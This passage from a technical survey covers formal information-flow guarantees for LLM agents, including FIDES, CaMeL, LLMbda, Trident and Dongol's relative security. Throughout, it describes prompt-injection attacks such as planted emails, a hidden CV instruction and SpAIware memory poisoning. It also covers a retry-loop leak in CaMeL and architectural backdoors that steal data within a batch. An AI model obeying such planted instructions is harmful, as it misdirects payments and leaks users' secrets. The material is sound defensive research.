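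Even if mail can reach the notes and the notes can reach an order, mail may not be able to reach an order. Cohen gives an example that carries over to the agent. Suppose a switch that never changes lets the agent either copy mail into its notes or consult the notes when ordering, but not both. Each flow is possible under one setting of the switch, but mail never affects an order. A tool that chains the two flows together would raise a false alarm.

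### Interference is a causal effect

The theorem of Tschantz and colleagues, that interference and causal effect coincide when the other inputs are fixed, rests on turning the machine into a causal model:

1. At each moment, the model has variables for X, the other inputs, the machine's internal state and its output. The next state depends on the current state and the inputs, and the output depends on the state. The inputs depend on the people who supply them and on earlier outputs, since a salesperson may reply to what the agent wrote.
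2. The probability of a whole run is a product with one factor for each variable. Intervening on all the inputs cuts their ties to people and earlier outputs, so the factors for the inputs drop out.
3. The remaining factors are the machine's own transition probabilities. The probability of an output sequence under the intervention is therefore P(o; x, z), the probability that the machine itself gives to that sequence on those inputs.
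4. Interference means that P differs between some x and x′ for some z. A causal effect means that the output's distribution differs between setting X to x and setting it to x′, with the other inputs set to z. By step 3, these are the same condition.

The agent that never opens its mail therefore satisfies noninterference, even if its logs are misleading, because setting the email by hand does not change the agent's output. Because of the theorem, researchers can also look for interference with randomized experiments when they cannot read a system's code. However, Tschantz and colleagues also proved that no such outside test can determine with certainty whether interference occurs.

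The intervention has to change the input itself. Datta and colleagues distinguish a person's race from the data field that records it. A different race would probably have meant a different address, job and spouse as well, so isolating how the system uses the field requires changing the field alone. For the purchasing agent, X is the text that arrives. Intervening on the supplier's decision to launch a sales campaign would be a different experiment, because the campaign might also lower B's prices.

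### Timing, unfinished runs and combined systems

Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output includes everything the system shows its users, and leave aside what people learn in other ways. Suppose an agent always picks the same supplier but takes two seconds longer when it has an email to read. It satisfies noninterference if the output is only the supplier, but not if the output includes the time of the order. Someone who cares about timing has to add it to the output o, and proving that timing reveals nothing about the input is a separate research problem. Antonopoulos, Gazzillo and colleagues (2017) offer one method in *Decomposition Instead of Self-composition for Proving the Absence of Timing Channels*.

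A program may also never finish, which leaves no final output to compare. Almost all security guarantees for programs are termination-insensitive, meaning they allow X to affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else. This exception can leak more than whether the program finished. Suppose an agent requests quotes from suppliers in alphabetical order and freezes when it reaches the one named in a confidential email. Anyone watching the requests learns the name, but a definition that compares only finished runs doesn't count this as a violation.

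The concession is hard even to state when the agent's behavior is random. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, first tried comparing output probabilities among finished runs only, and concluded that this was wrong. Suppose that without the email, an agent picks A with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.60. With the email, a quarter of the runs that would have ended in A hang instead, so the probabilities become 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.10 for hanging. The email affects only whether a run finishes, yet B's share of the finished runs rises from 60 to 67 percent.

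Garby and colleagues instead ask whether the two sets of probabilities could become equal if more runs finished. Their test adds up the larger of the two probabilities for each output, and the agent passes if the sum is at most 1. Here the sum is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1, so this agent passes, while the original purchasing agent gives 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 and fails. For agents that always finish, the definition is the same as exact probabilistic noninterference. If an agent passes but sometimes doesn't finish, the total variation distance between the two sets of output probabilities cannot exceed the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.05 in the example.

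Runs that a security check blocks also count as unfinished. If the check's decision to block depends on a secret, each run can reveal one bit of that secret. Leaking one bit may be tolerable, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, a defence against planted instructions, ran its checks inside an ordinary retry loop that the checks did not cover. An attacker could force repeated retries and extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

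Two agents can each satisfy noninterference but violate it as a pair. Suppose a second agent never sees the email but chooses between two delivery firms using the same random number as the agent that reverses its number when an email arrives. Each agent picks its first option half the time, with or without an email. But on days without an email, both pick their first option or both pick their second, while on days with an email, one picks its first and the other its second. Using separate random numbers would prevent this.

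The definition can also miss influence that comes back through feedback from outside the system. Tschantz and colleagues consider a case where Google passes a visitor's information to an advertiser, who then changes the input it sends Google, and this changes the ads. Google's ads do not depend on the information when the advertiser's input is held fixed, but the combined system of Google and the advertiser violates noninterference. Similarly, a purchasing agent might ignore an email when choosing a supplier but forward it to a colleague who edits the catalogue. If the output is the choice of supplier, the agent satisfies the definition, which holds the catalogue fixed. But if the colleague believes the email and improves supplier B's entry, B may still get the order.

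## Proving noninterference for the program around the model

Every token in a language model's context can affect every token that comes after it. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) conclude that zero influence is too strict a target for the model itself, because an analysis must either assume that everything affects everything or require too much computation to run. Once the purchasing agent's model has read the email recommending supplier B, the safe assumption is that the email affected whatever the model writes next.

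The program around the model is ordinary software that decides which text each model call receives and which tool calls go through. Security researchers prove noninterference for this program rather than for the model. Their proofs assume nothing about what the model does with the text it gets, so the program has to keep the email out of every model call whose output matters.

### Labels

The program tracks possible influence by labelling every piece of data. The simplest scheme has two labels for integrity, "trusted" and "untrusted", and two for confidentiality, "public" and "secret". Anything computed from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive of their labels, so a sentence that combines the trusted catalogue with an untrusted email is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list everyone who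 could have written to the data. The list for combined data is the union of the separate lists.

Labels have to follow decisions as well as text. If the program places an order only when an email mentions a strike, the order must be labeled untrusted, even though it contains none of the email's text.

A model's reply takes the combined label of its whole context, including parts that made no difference to the reply, so a reply can be labeled "untrusted" even if no untrusted text affected it. If the tracking is sound, however, no untrusted text could have changed a value labeled "trusted".

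If an agent puts every tool result straight into its model's context, one email from outside makes all its later plans and tool calls untrusted. A rule that only trusted decisions may spend money would then stop the agent from ordering anything.

### One purchase, step by step

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A planner chooses which tools to call but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but cannot call tools. Costa and colleagues combined this design with labels in their system, FIDES.

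Suppose a manager asks the purchasing agent to order paper from the cheaper supplier in the company's catalogue, and to put a summary of the latest supplier email in the order's comment box. An agent built like FIDES would proceed as follows:

1. The program labels the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the catalogue "trusted", and the text of the email "untrusted".
2. The planner calls the mail tool. The program stores the email's text in a variable and adds only the variable's name, "email-1", to the planner's context, which stays trusted.
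3. The planner reads the catalogue, where A has the lower price.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize email-1. The program stores the result as "summary-1", labels it "untrusted" because it came from the email, and again shows the planner only the name.
5. The planner proposes an order for 500 boxes from A, with summary-1 as the comment.
6. The program checks the labels against the company's policy before it places the order. The decision to order, the supplier and the quantity must be trusted, but the comment need not be. The order passes, and the program fills in the text of the summary.

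If the email contains an instruction to buy from B, the quarantined model may follow it but can only write a strange summary. If the planner reads the text of email-1, its context becomes untrusted and the check in step 6 blocks the order.

Comparing two runs with different emails and the same random numbers shows why the supplier cannot depend on the email's text. The planner starts with the same context in both runs, so it makes the same first call. The program returns a variable's name, which is also the same, so the contexts still match and so does the planner's next output. Repeating the argument for every step shows that both runs order the same quantity from the same supplier. This is Rushby's step-by-step method, with the planner's context as the part of the state that must be the same in both runs. The argument needs only one fact about the model, that identical contexts give identical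 output probabilities, so it holds even if the model is easily misled.

The comment depends on the email, so it cannot be part of the output that the proof covers. The proof also compares one email with another, not with an empty inbox. The planner can see that a variable called email-1 exists, and that variable would not exist without the email. For the proof to cover an empty inbox too, the program has to hide the number of emails from the planner, for example by storing the whole inbox as one untrusted value.

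### From one agent loop to every program

Garby and colleagues report that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for its own agent loop. The theorem holds for any set of tools, but not for an agent with a different structure.

For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property weaker than noninterference, called explicit secrecy, assuming the model is deterministic. It requires that, along any fixed sequence of actions, secret data never changes what the agent writes to public places. It does not limit what an observer can learn from which sequence the agent followed. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if a confidential budget exceeds a threshold. Even if the email doesn't mention the budget and the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, the supplier learns something about the budget by receiving the email. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because full noninterference would essentially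 forbid the agent from calling any tool with public effects after a tool that may read a secret.

CaMeL is more flexible than FIDES because its planner writes a program for each task, but it has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks labels. When a program changes a variable only under some secret condition, CaMeL raises the variable's label if the change happens but leaves the label unchanged if it doesn't. Yet an unchanged variable also reveals whether the condition held, as in Cohen's example. Garby and colleagues also report that inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text could cause CaMeL to label the result as trusted. Both faults are in how CaMeL passes labels on, so fixing them would not require changing the two-model design.

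LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every rule for running a program passes the labels on. If a program tries to change the public record of a conversation based on a secret condition, LLMbda stops the run. Stopping the run leaks a small amount of information, which termination-insensitive guarantees allow. Code that the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so the model cannot remove a label by writing a program.

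The main theorem states that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, including programs that the model writes during the run. The proof compares the real program with an imaginary version that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see, and puts an empty value in its place:

1. The skipping version gives every observable result at least as much probability as the real program does, because a computation that it skips can no longer hang.
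2. The skipping version gives the same probabilities for any two inputs that differ only in hidden data, because it never uses that data.
3. The probabilities of the real program on both inputs therefore lie below one common set of probabilities, which adds up to at most 1.

For the earlier agent that sometimes hangs, the common set is 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B.

Garby and colleagues checked all of this in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They also wrote the interpreter that calls the model in Lean, and proved that its results have the probabilities used in the theorem. The proof therefore applies to the interpreter they run, whereas researchers often verify a design on paper and then run a separate program that is supposed to match it.

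### Two failures in 1,296 attacked runs

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. This benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. They tested 16 tasks against nine attacks on three models, with three repetitions, and the attacker succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs.

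Most of the attacks had little chance of succeeding against this kind of agent. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that never appears in a plan written before the agent reads any untrusted data. Both failures occurred in the 423 runs of the other 47 pairs.

Both failures involved GPT-5.2 and the same pair, in which the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Randori's planner may endorse data, which means relabeling it as trusted, and in these runs it endorsed the file's contents. The noninterference theorem for untrusted data covers only programs that never endorse anything, so the failures do not contradict it. A second theorem covers programs that do endorse data and guarantees that endorsing untrusted data cannot cause secrets to leak.

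In a plan without endorsement, the tool's label check would have blocked the payment. The experiment does not test this directly, because the runs without endorsement used only Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5, which had resisted every attack anyway. Without endorsement, Qwen completed 30 of 48 unattacked runs instead of 36, and MiMo completed 26 instead of 31.

The labels also complicated retrying after an error. If a plan fails after reading a web page, the error message may depend on the page, so any plan the model writes in response is untrusted. Randori avoids this by testing its plans in an invented world, where all the data is trusted, until one works. It then runs that plan on real data.

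### Counting what the planner learns

A planner that receives no information from an email cannot carry out a request in it. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that gives the planner a limited amount of information and counts it in bits. The planner may send the quarantined model questions with a fixed list of possible answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. An answer with k possible values counts as log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer counts as one bit and a choice among eight suppliers counts as three. An ordinary program, the monitor, counts these bits against an influence budget β. It counts reports of success or failure that might depend on hidden data against a second budget, σ. Free text stays hidden in variables, as in FIDES.

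The main theorem limits how many different traces an attacker can choose from, where a trace is the record of the planner's proposals, the replies it receives and the executed calls. If the trusted inputs, the random numbers and the user's decisions are fixed, the planner's actions depend only on the replies. Three replies with k₁, k₂ and k₃ possible values allow at most k₁ × k₂ × k₃ sequences. This is 2 to the power of their total bits, counting log₂ k bits for a reply with k possible values. The limit holds even if later questions depend on earlier replies. All possible emails together can therefore produce at most 2^(β+σ) different traces. If both budgets, β and σ, are zero, only one trace is possible, which is noninterference.

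In one test, a user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers, choose the cheapest one that could arrive on time, and pay that supplier through the account in the company's past transactions. An attacker had added a note to one offer with a different account number. The planner's queries returned one bit per offer on whether it could meet the deadline, and 2.8 bits on which of six past transactions belonged to the chosen supplier. The number of records in the reply to the payment took 6 bits, and four reports of success took one bit each. Budgets of exactly that size would allow about 29,000 traces. The note could have changed a "yes" to a "no", but it could not have given the planner an account number. Trident paid the supplier in all three repetitions, while an undefended agent paid the attacker in all three.

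A limit on the number of traces does not limit how harmful each one can be. For a purchasing agent with two suppliers, one bit is enough to decide the order, so an email could change the probability of ordering from B from 0 to 1 within a one-bit budget. The limit also doesn't cover the contents of hidden variables. In the payment test, the price came from the offer itself, so only a spending cap in the company's policy could have stopped an inflated amount.

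In the main experiments, *Trident* set the budgets high enough that they never ran out, so the good results came from hiding text, checking tool calls against a policy and asking the user. On tasks that depend on untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and 19 bits allow 524,288 traces. No attack on these tasks succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When the user granted every request, 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

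### The cost in blocked tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion with GPT-4o when there was no attack. For an ordinary agent that reads everything, turning the checks on reduced completion from 98.8 to 37.5 percent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3 to 20 percent on its Slack tasks. FIDES completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks and 47.6 percent of the Slack tasks. In Garby and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

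Better models cannot recover all of this loss. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is. If a task is not data independent, an agent that makes the same tool calls for every email will fail it in some cases. They sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand and found that 20 are not data independent. *Trident* adds ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 7.4 percent of the runs on this benchmark, and FIDES completed 4.4 percent. CaMeL's policy blocked a harmless call in 574 of the 1,215 runs with that model, counting runs with and without attacks.

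Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, so an undefended agent that never asks is the wrong baseline. If both agents may ask for approval, labels reduce the number of requests, because the agent that uses them needs to ask only when a call fails the check. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that it could plan around them, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But the email can also influence the order through the approval step. If the agent shows the manager a proposed order from B along with B's sales pitch, the manager can still be persuaded by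 the pitch to approve the order.

Another way to lose fewer tasks is to fix less of the plan in advance. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that click and type on a screen. Before each action, the planner sees the screen with untrusted areas masked and writes a small program that fixes which questions to ask about those areas and how to use the answers. A separate step finds where to click, also on the masked screen, so a misleading advertisement cannot redirect a correctly chosen click. In 6,000 runs without attacks, the agent completed 53.55 percent of tasks, close to the 55.12 percent of an undefended agent. A version of CaMeL for screens, which fixes a program for the whole task, completed 13.17 percent. But Secure-CUA lets untrusted text influence each action in any way the small program allows, so its guarantee is weaker than noninterference.

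### Grading influence by the model's geometry

Štorek and colleagues try to replace the all-or-nothing label with a number of bits. Their method, GIF, uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It measures how much the model's next token Y would reveal about a small random change u to the email's embeddings, where u is drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction. This quantity is the mutual information between u and Y, which is zero exactly when the two are independent.

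Computing this quantity exactly is not practical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the actual prompt by a linear function with added noise. The information then has a simple formula, and they prove, again with a check in Lean, that

I(u; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ).

On the right, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M describes how much a change in each direction affects the model's output probabilities. The last term becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks.

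In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, the company's real criteria score 27, and the rest of the context scores 16. On three benchmarks, GIF caught almost all of the harmful flows. Scores from a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so the method could work with commercial models whose internals are closed.

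GIF does not compare the run with one in which the email is absent or different. The theorem covers only changes far too small to turn one email into another, so a low score does not bound the effect of deleting the email. The score can even be low when the email's influence is overwhelming. With two possible outputs, M contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of B. This factor is 0.21 when p is 0.70 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. An email that makes B almost certain can therefore score lower than one that makes B only slightly more likely, although deleting the first email would have a far larger effect. GIF works well for flagging places that another model should check, but it cannot certify non-influence.

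### Keeping users in one batch apart

In one case, researchers have proved noninterference inside the model's own computation. Companies run requests from several users through a model together, as a batch, to use their hardware efficiently. Each user's output should depend only on that user's input. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) show in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that someone who can edit a model's structure can break this separation, and they describe a checker that detects such edits.

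The checker works on the model's computation graph, which lists every operation and the data that flows between operations. It gives each user a number and attaches two labels to every value, the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have affected it. When an operation combines values, the result takes the lowest of the low labels and the highest of the high ones. A value computed only from user 3's data has the labels (3, 3), and combining it with data from user 1 gives (1, 3). Once the two labels differ, they can never become equal again, so if every output value has its own user's number as both labels, no other user's data can have affected it. Storing two numbers for each value takes far less memory than storing the full set of users.

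Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It proved 361 free of leaks between users, found that 269 mixed users' data, and reached neither conclusion for the other 1,050. The mixing came from an operation that compresses numbers to save memory. The operation sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can change how another's is rounded. This seems unintended and may be hard to exploit. Each proof applies only to the exact input sizes that the checker analysed, so a company would have to repeat the analysis for every size it uses.

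The same method could not prove that an email in a model's context has no effect on later outputs. Users in a batch are supposed to stay separate at every step, so a proof only has to confirm that they do. But a language model is designed to mix all the earlier tokens in its context, so the checker would correctly report that the email can affect every output after it.

Batching could also violate an assumption of LLMbda's theorem, that the probabilities of a reply depend only on the conversation sent to the model. If a provider put the planner's request and the quarantined model's request in the same batch, and the model mixed information between them, the email could affect the planner without entering its context.

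### What each guarantee takes on trust

| System | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | The user, the models, the tools' code, the labels on incoming data and the policy for each tool. Attackers must not see the model's queries and replies or learn from timing. |
| LLMbda (Garby and colleagues) | Lean, the code that sends requests to the model, the labels on data sources and the checks inside tools. Replies must be independent draws that depend only on the conversation. The proof treats tools as part of the program, not as outside services. |
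| Trident (*Trident*) | The monitor, the company-wide policy, the approval screen, the user, the solver that compares policies, and each tool's declaration of what it reads and changes. No model has to behave well. |
| Secure-CUA (Choudhary and colleagues) | The division of each screen into trusted and untrusted parts, the agent's code and model, and the browser or operating system. |
| GIF (Štorek and colleagues) | The smoothness of the model near the actual prompt, and the closeness of any smaller stand-in model to the real one, which the theorem does not cover. |
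| Batch isolation checker (Küchler and colleagues) | The server, the handling of stored data between steps, and the compiler that turns the graph into running code. Input sizes and positions in the batch must not carry secrets. |

All four agent systems in the table depend on someone correctly deciding which data is untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. With policy checks on, no real attack succeeded, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. *Trident* treats every source as untrusted unless an administrator declares otherwise. It also treats anything the agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted. If the agent reads an email on Monday and saves the note "B is reliable", that note is still untrusted when the agent uses it on Tuesday.

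The proofs concern only the program around the model, so an operator can set up the agent systems without access to the model's weights. But a company's suppliers and customers cannot easily confirm that it runs the program it proved correct, or that it labelled its data properly.

The labels also do not track influence that occurs outside the program. If a colleague reads B's email and then improves a catalogue entry, the entry keeps its "trusted" label. The model's weights have no label for anything in the training data.

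## Allowing some influence: release rules and reference agents

Noninterference is too strict for an agent that has to act on its mail, for example by taking up a discount or paying the amount on an invoice. It is also too strict for an agent that has to reveal some private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that replies to meeting requests with its user's availability. These replies violate noninterference, which would require that nothing a stranger receives depends on the calendar.

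A weaker standard has to separate the influence the agent needs to do its job from the rest. It can use rules that specify which influence is allowed, or compare the agent with a reference agent whose behaviour people already accept.

### Rules that name what may pass

Declassification relabels secret data as public, and endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent acknowledges an email and puts the email's category in the subject line. A quarantined model reads the email and suggests a category. The program matches the suggestion to a fixed list, endorses the result and sends the reply. A hostile email can change which category appears but cannot put its own words in the subject line. With n categories, the email controls at most log₂ n bits.

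In LLMbda, endorsement sets the integrity part of a label to a value the programmer names and leaves the confidentiality part unchanged. If a summary draws on both an email and a secret budget, endorsing it makes it trusted but leaves it secret. The result also carries the label of any decision that led to the endorsement, so a program cannot hide an untrusted decision by endorsing a constant whose choice depends on it.

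Endorsement leaves the confidentiality part of the label unchanged, so it cannot cause secrets to leak, by Garby and colleagues' second theorem. Swapping the two parts of the label gives declassification, with a matching guarantee for integrity. The guarantee depends on how the designer divides the label. If the designer counts everything as integrity, endorsement can relabel secrets too, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

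No theorem shows that a particular endorsement was wise. Randori's planner writes its endorsements before it reads any outside data, so a hostile email cannot add one. The planner can still endorse something it should not, as it did in the two successful attacks, but auditors can at least find every endorsement by searching the plan for one keyword. FIDES has an optional rule that lets through any value from a small set, such as a yes or no. Garby and colleagues object that nobody looking at a run can distinguish an intended release from a leak of the same form. Both systems also face Dongol's objection that someone would have to write new rules for each task, because a model chooses the agent's behaviour afresh each time.

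Alpay and Alpay build the release rule into the definition of security. A function L extracts the information in the untrusted text that the policy allows to influence the agent, and the definition compares a hostile text only with harmless texts that have the same value of L. For the purchasing agent, L might return the price and delivery date. The agent may then choose a cheaper offer, but two emails with the same price and date must lead to almost the same probability of a forbidden action. Alpay and Alpay also describe this as a comparison with an ideal agent that receives only the trusted instructions and the value of L. This ideal agent is already a reference agent, but someone still has to write L.

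### An agent that never obeys strangers

Dongol uses the task itself in place of a written release rule. The method, called relative security, applies to agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted text. A language model carries out the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email, and a monitor allows or refuses each tool call. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model reads untrusted text only as data and never follows instructions in it.

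A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker text but different secrets, in which the attacker observes different things. The deployed agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between two secrets, the reference agent also has a leak between those two secrets. The reference agent's leak may use a different attacker text from the deployed agent's.

In Dongol's Meeting Reply case, Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. The reference agent would have ignored that email, but it would have sent the same calendar in reply to a meeting request. The attacker has gained nothing new, so the agent satisfies relative security. In the Reset Code case, the agent also holds a password reset code from another task, and the email tells it to include the code. No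 email makes the reference agent send the code, so an agent that obeys violates relative security.

A secure verdict means that if obeying the email let the attacker tell two secrets apart, the plan could also have revealed that difference in response to some other email. It does not mean that the email had no influence, since the email changed what the agent did in Meeting Reply.

Relative security can be too permissive. Suppose the plan is to let a stranger guess a four-digit code and reply "right" or "wrong", but an injected instruction makes the agent send the whole code. For any two codes, the reference agent's replies would also differ if the stranger guessed one of them. The agent is therefore relatively secure, even though one guess under the plan would usually rule out only one of the 10,000 codes. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, requires the reference agent's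 email to be chosen from the attacker's actual email alone, without using the secrets. The agent fails this version because no single guess can distinguish every pair of codes.

### The fence theorem and 25 small agents

A fence is a monitor that revokes tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the fence covers every tool that an injected instruction can call and never gives those tools back. The proof matches each run of the deployed agent with a reference run:

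1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has nothing to obey, so both agents take the same steps.
2. After that read, the monitor refuses every injected call. The attacker sees nothing, and the reference agent waits.
3. A refusal leaves the monitor's state unchanged, so the monitor treats each planned step the same way in both runs.
4. The two runs therefore have the same secrets, attacker text and observations.

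The theorem assumes that a trusted program carries out the plan and that every read and tool call goes through the monitor. The attacker may see the content and order of outgoing messages, but not refusals or timing. Each injected instruction must be a single tool call. If it can be a whole program, it can copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends, and the fence will not stop this unless the program runs in a sandbox.

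The model must also obey injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. Secrets may affect the content of an injected call, but not whether or when the model makes it. This is probably the hardest assumption to defend for a real language model, because everything in its context can affect whether it obeys.

The fence can also stop useful work. If an email could trigger an order, the purchasing agent loses its ordering tool as soon as it opens its email. Relative security does not count this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it.

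Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents, with Claude generating the proofs and the proof checker Isabelle verifying them. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for the other six the verdict depends on what the attacker can see or what the model and its injected programs can do. Many of the secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example. These cases bear on common defences:

| Defence | Verdict |
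|---|---|
| The plan gives up the sending tool before reading the email | Secure |
| The plan gives up the sending tool just after reading the email | Leaks data already in memory |
| The user approves the next message, whatever it says | Leaks, because an injected message can use the approval |
| The user approves the exact text of a message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the messages |
| The monitor allows one message, and the plan sends it before reading the email | Secure against injected messages |
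| The monitor allows one message, and the plan sends it after reading the email | Leaks, because an injected message can go first |
| The program marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model complies |

A fence can fail when an agent keeps notes between sessions. In SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, a web page planted an instruction in the chatbot's long-term memory, which loaded into every later conversation. Dongol models a fence that returns the tools at the start of each session and treats the memory as trusted, and proves that it leaks. The fence works again if loading the memory counts as an untrusted read. Loading the purchasing agent's note "B is reliable" would also have to count as one.

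Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, including the ordinary agent loop, in which each tool result helps determine the next call. These agents have no plan that predates the untrusted text, so a reference agent would have nothing to run.

### Judging actions as well as leaks

Relative security covers only leaks, so an agent can satisfy it even if an email causes it to send an order to the wrong supplier. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions. Roughly, whenever something other than the trusted inputs changes what an agent does, there must be some untrusted text that could lead the reference agent through the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions.

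Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email says "change the payee to Mallory" and the agent obeys, it passes, because an invoice that named Mallory as payee would have had the same result. If the email says to pay Mallory £1,000 as well and the agent does, it fails, because no invoice would make the reference agent send two payments. It also fails if it obeys an instruction to delete the email. An agent passes if it pays both Bob and Mallory whatever the invoice says, because the invoice did not cause that bug.

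For the purchasing agent, whether an email's influence counts as a violation depends on the plan. If the plan is to order from the cheaper supplier in the catalogue, no email can change the reference agent's choice, so an email that makes the purchasing agent order from B is a violation. If the plan is to follow recommendations in emails, the reference agent orders from B after some email, so the definition allows any trick that produces the same order. Like other definitions that compare only which outputs are possible, this one misses a change in an output's probability from 0.60 to 0.70.

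An agent can pass both tests and still do something that the reference agent never does. Suppose it reveals a secret and makes a payment in every run, while the reference agent does only one of the two in each run. Some reference runs match the leak and others match the payment, but none matches both. Dongol's third property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions.

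### Near access-freeness

The reference can also be a model with different training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from the rule that a plaintiff in a copyright case must show both access to the work and substantial similarity. They compare a model p with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

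p(y given x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y given x).

This version of the definition uses the strictest measure of distance. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs similar to C shows that p copies C at most 2ᵏ times as often as the safe model does. If the safe model would reproduce a long passage by accident once in 10³⁰ attempts, a model with k = 10 does so at most about once in 10²⁷.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the data in two, with each work in only one half. They train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves and give each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities that q₁ and q₂ assign it. These smaller values add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions. Dividing by that sum to normalize them makes no output more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as under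 either model, so k is at most −log₂(1 − TV).

Suppose the two models behave identically, except that each recites a different memorized poem half the time. The smaller of the two models' probabilities for each poem is 0, so the combined model never recites either. The distance between the models is 0.5 and k is 1. The guarantee covers only outputs, so the weights could still contain both poems.

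### Copying despite the guarantee

Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can copy their training data word for word. (This is not the Cohen who defined strong dependence in 1977.) In one construction, the training algorithm stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user enters the description, the model trained on the work returns the work with probability 1, while the other model gives the work a tiny but positive probability. The first model gives every other output probability 0, so after rescaling, the combined model also returns the work with probability 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k depends on the prompt and is very large for this one.

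Even a small k for every prompt does not prevent a user from extracting the training data, because each answer may reveal up to k bits and the definition sets no limit on the total. Cohen constructs models whose every answer is within k bits of pure coin flips, yet a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 0.99.

Cohen's alternative compares whole interactions between a user and a model, including any number of prompts and whatever the user already knows. Each work has its own imagined clean room, where the model's training data lacks that work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in every clean room, the chance of copying either the removed work or any work the real training data gives no access to is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work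 with the real model.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if no work's protected expression appears in more than one training item. For each work in the data, privacy limits the real chance of copying to e^ε times the clean-room chance, plus δ. Adding this up over N works, and allowing β for works outside the data, gives

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10 percent risk needs β to be about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives a figure of about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε, or about 148. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the correction moves the required β from the easy end of that range to near the hard end.

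Cohen says nobody can check whether a user is blameless, not even the user. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can examine. Cohen thinks it feasible to prepare tens of thousands of suitable items, but not to prepare enough to train a large model from scratch.

### When the reference misbehaves

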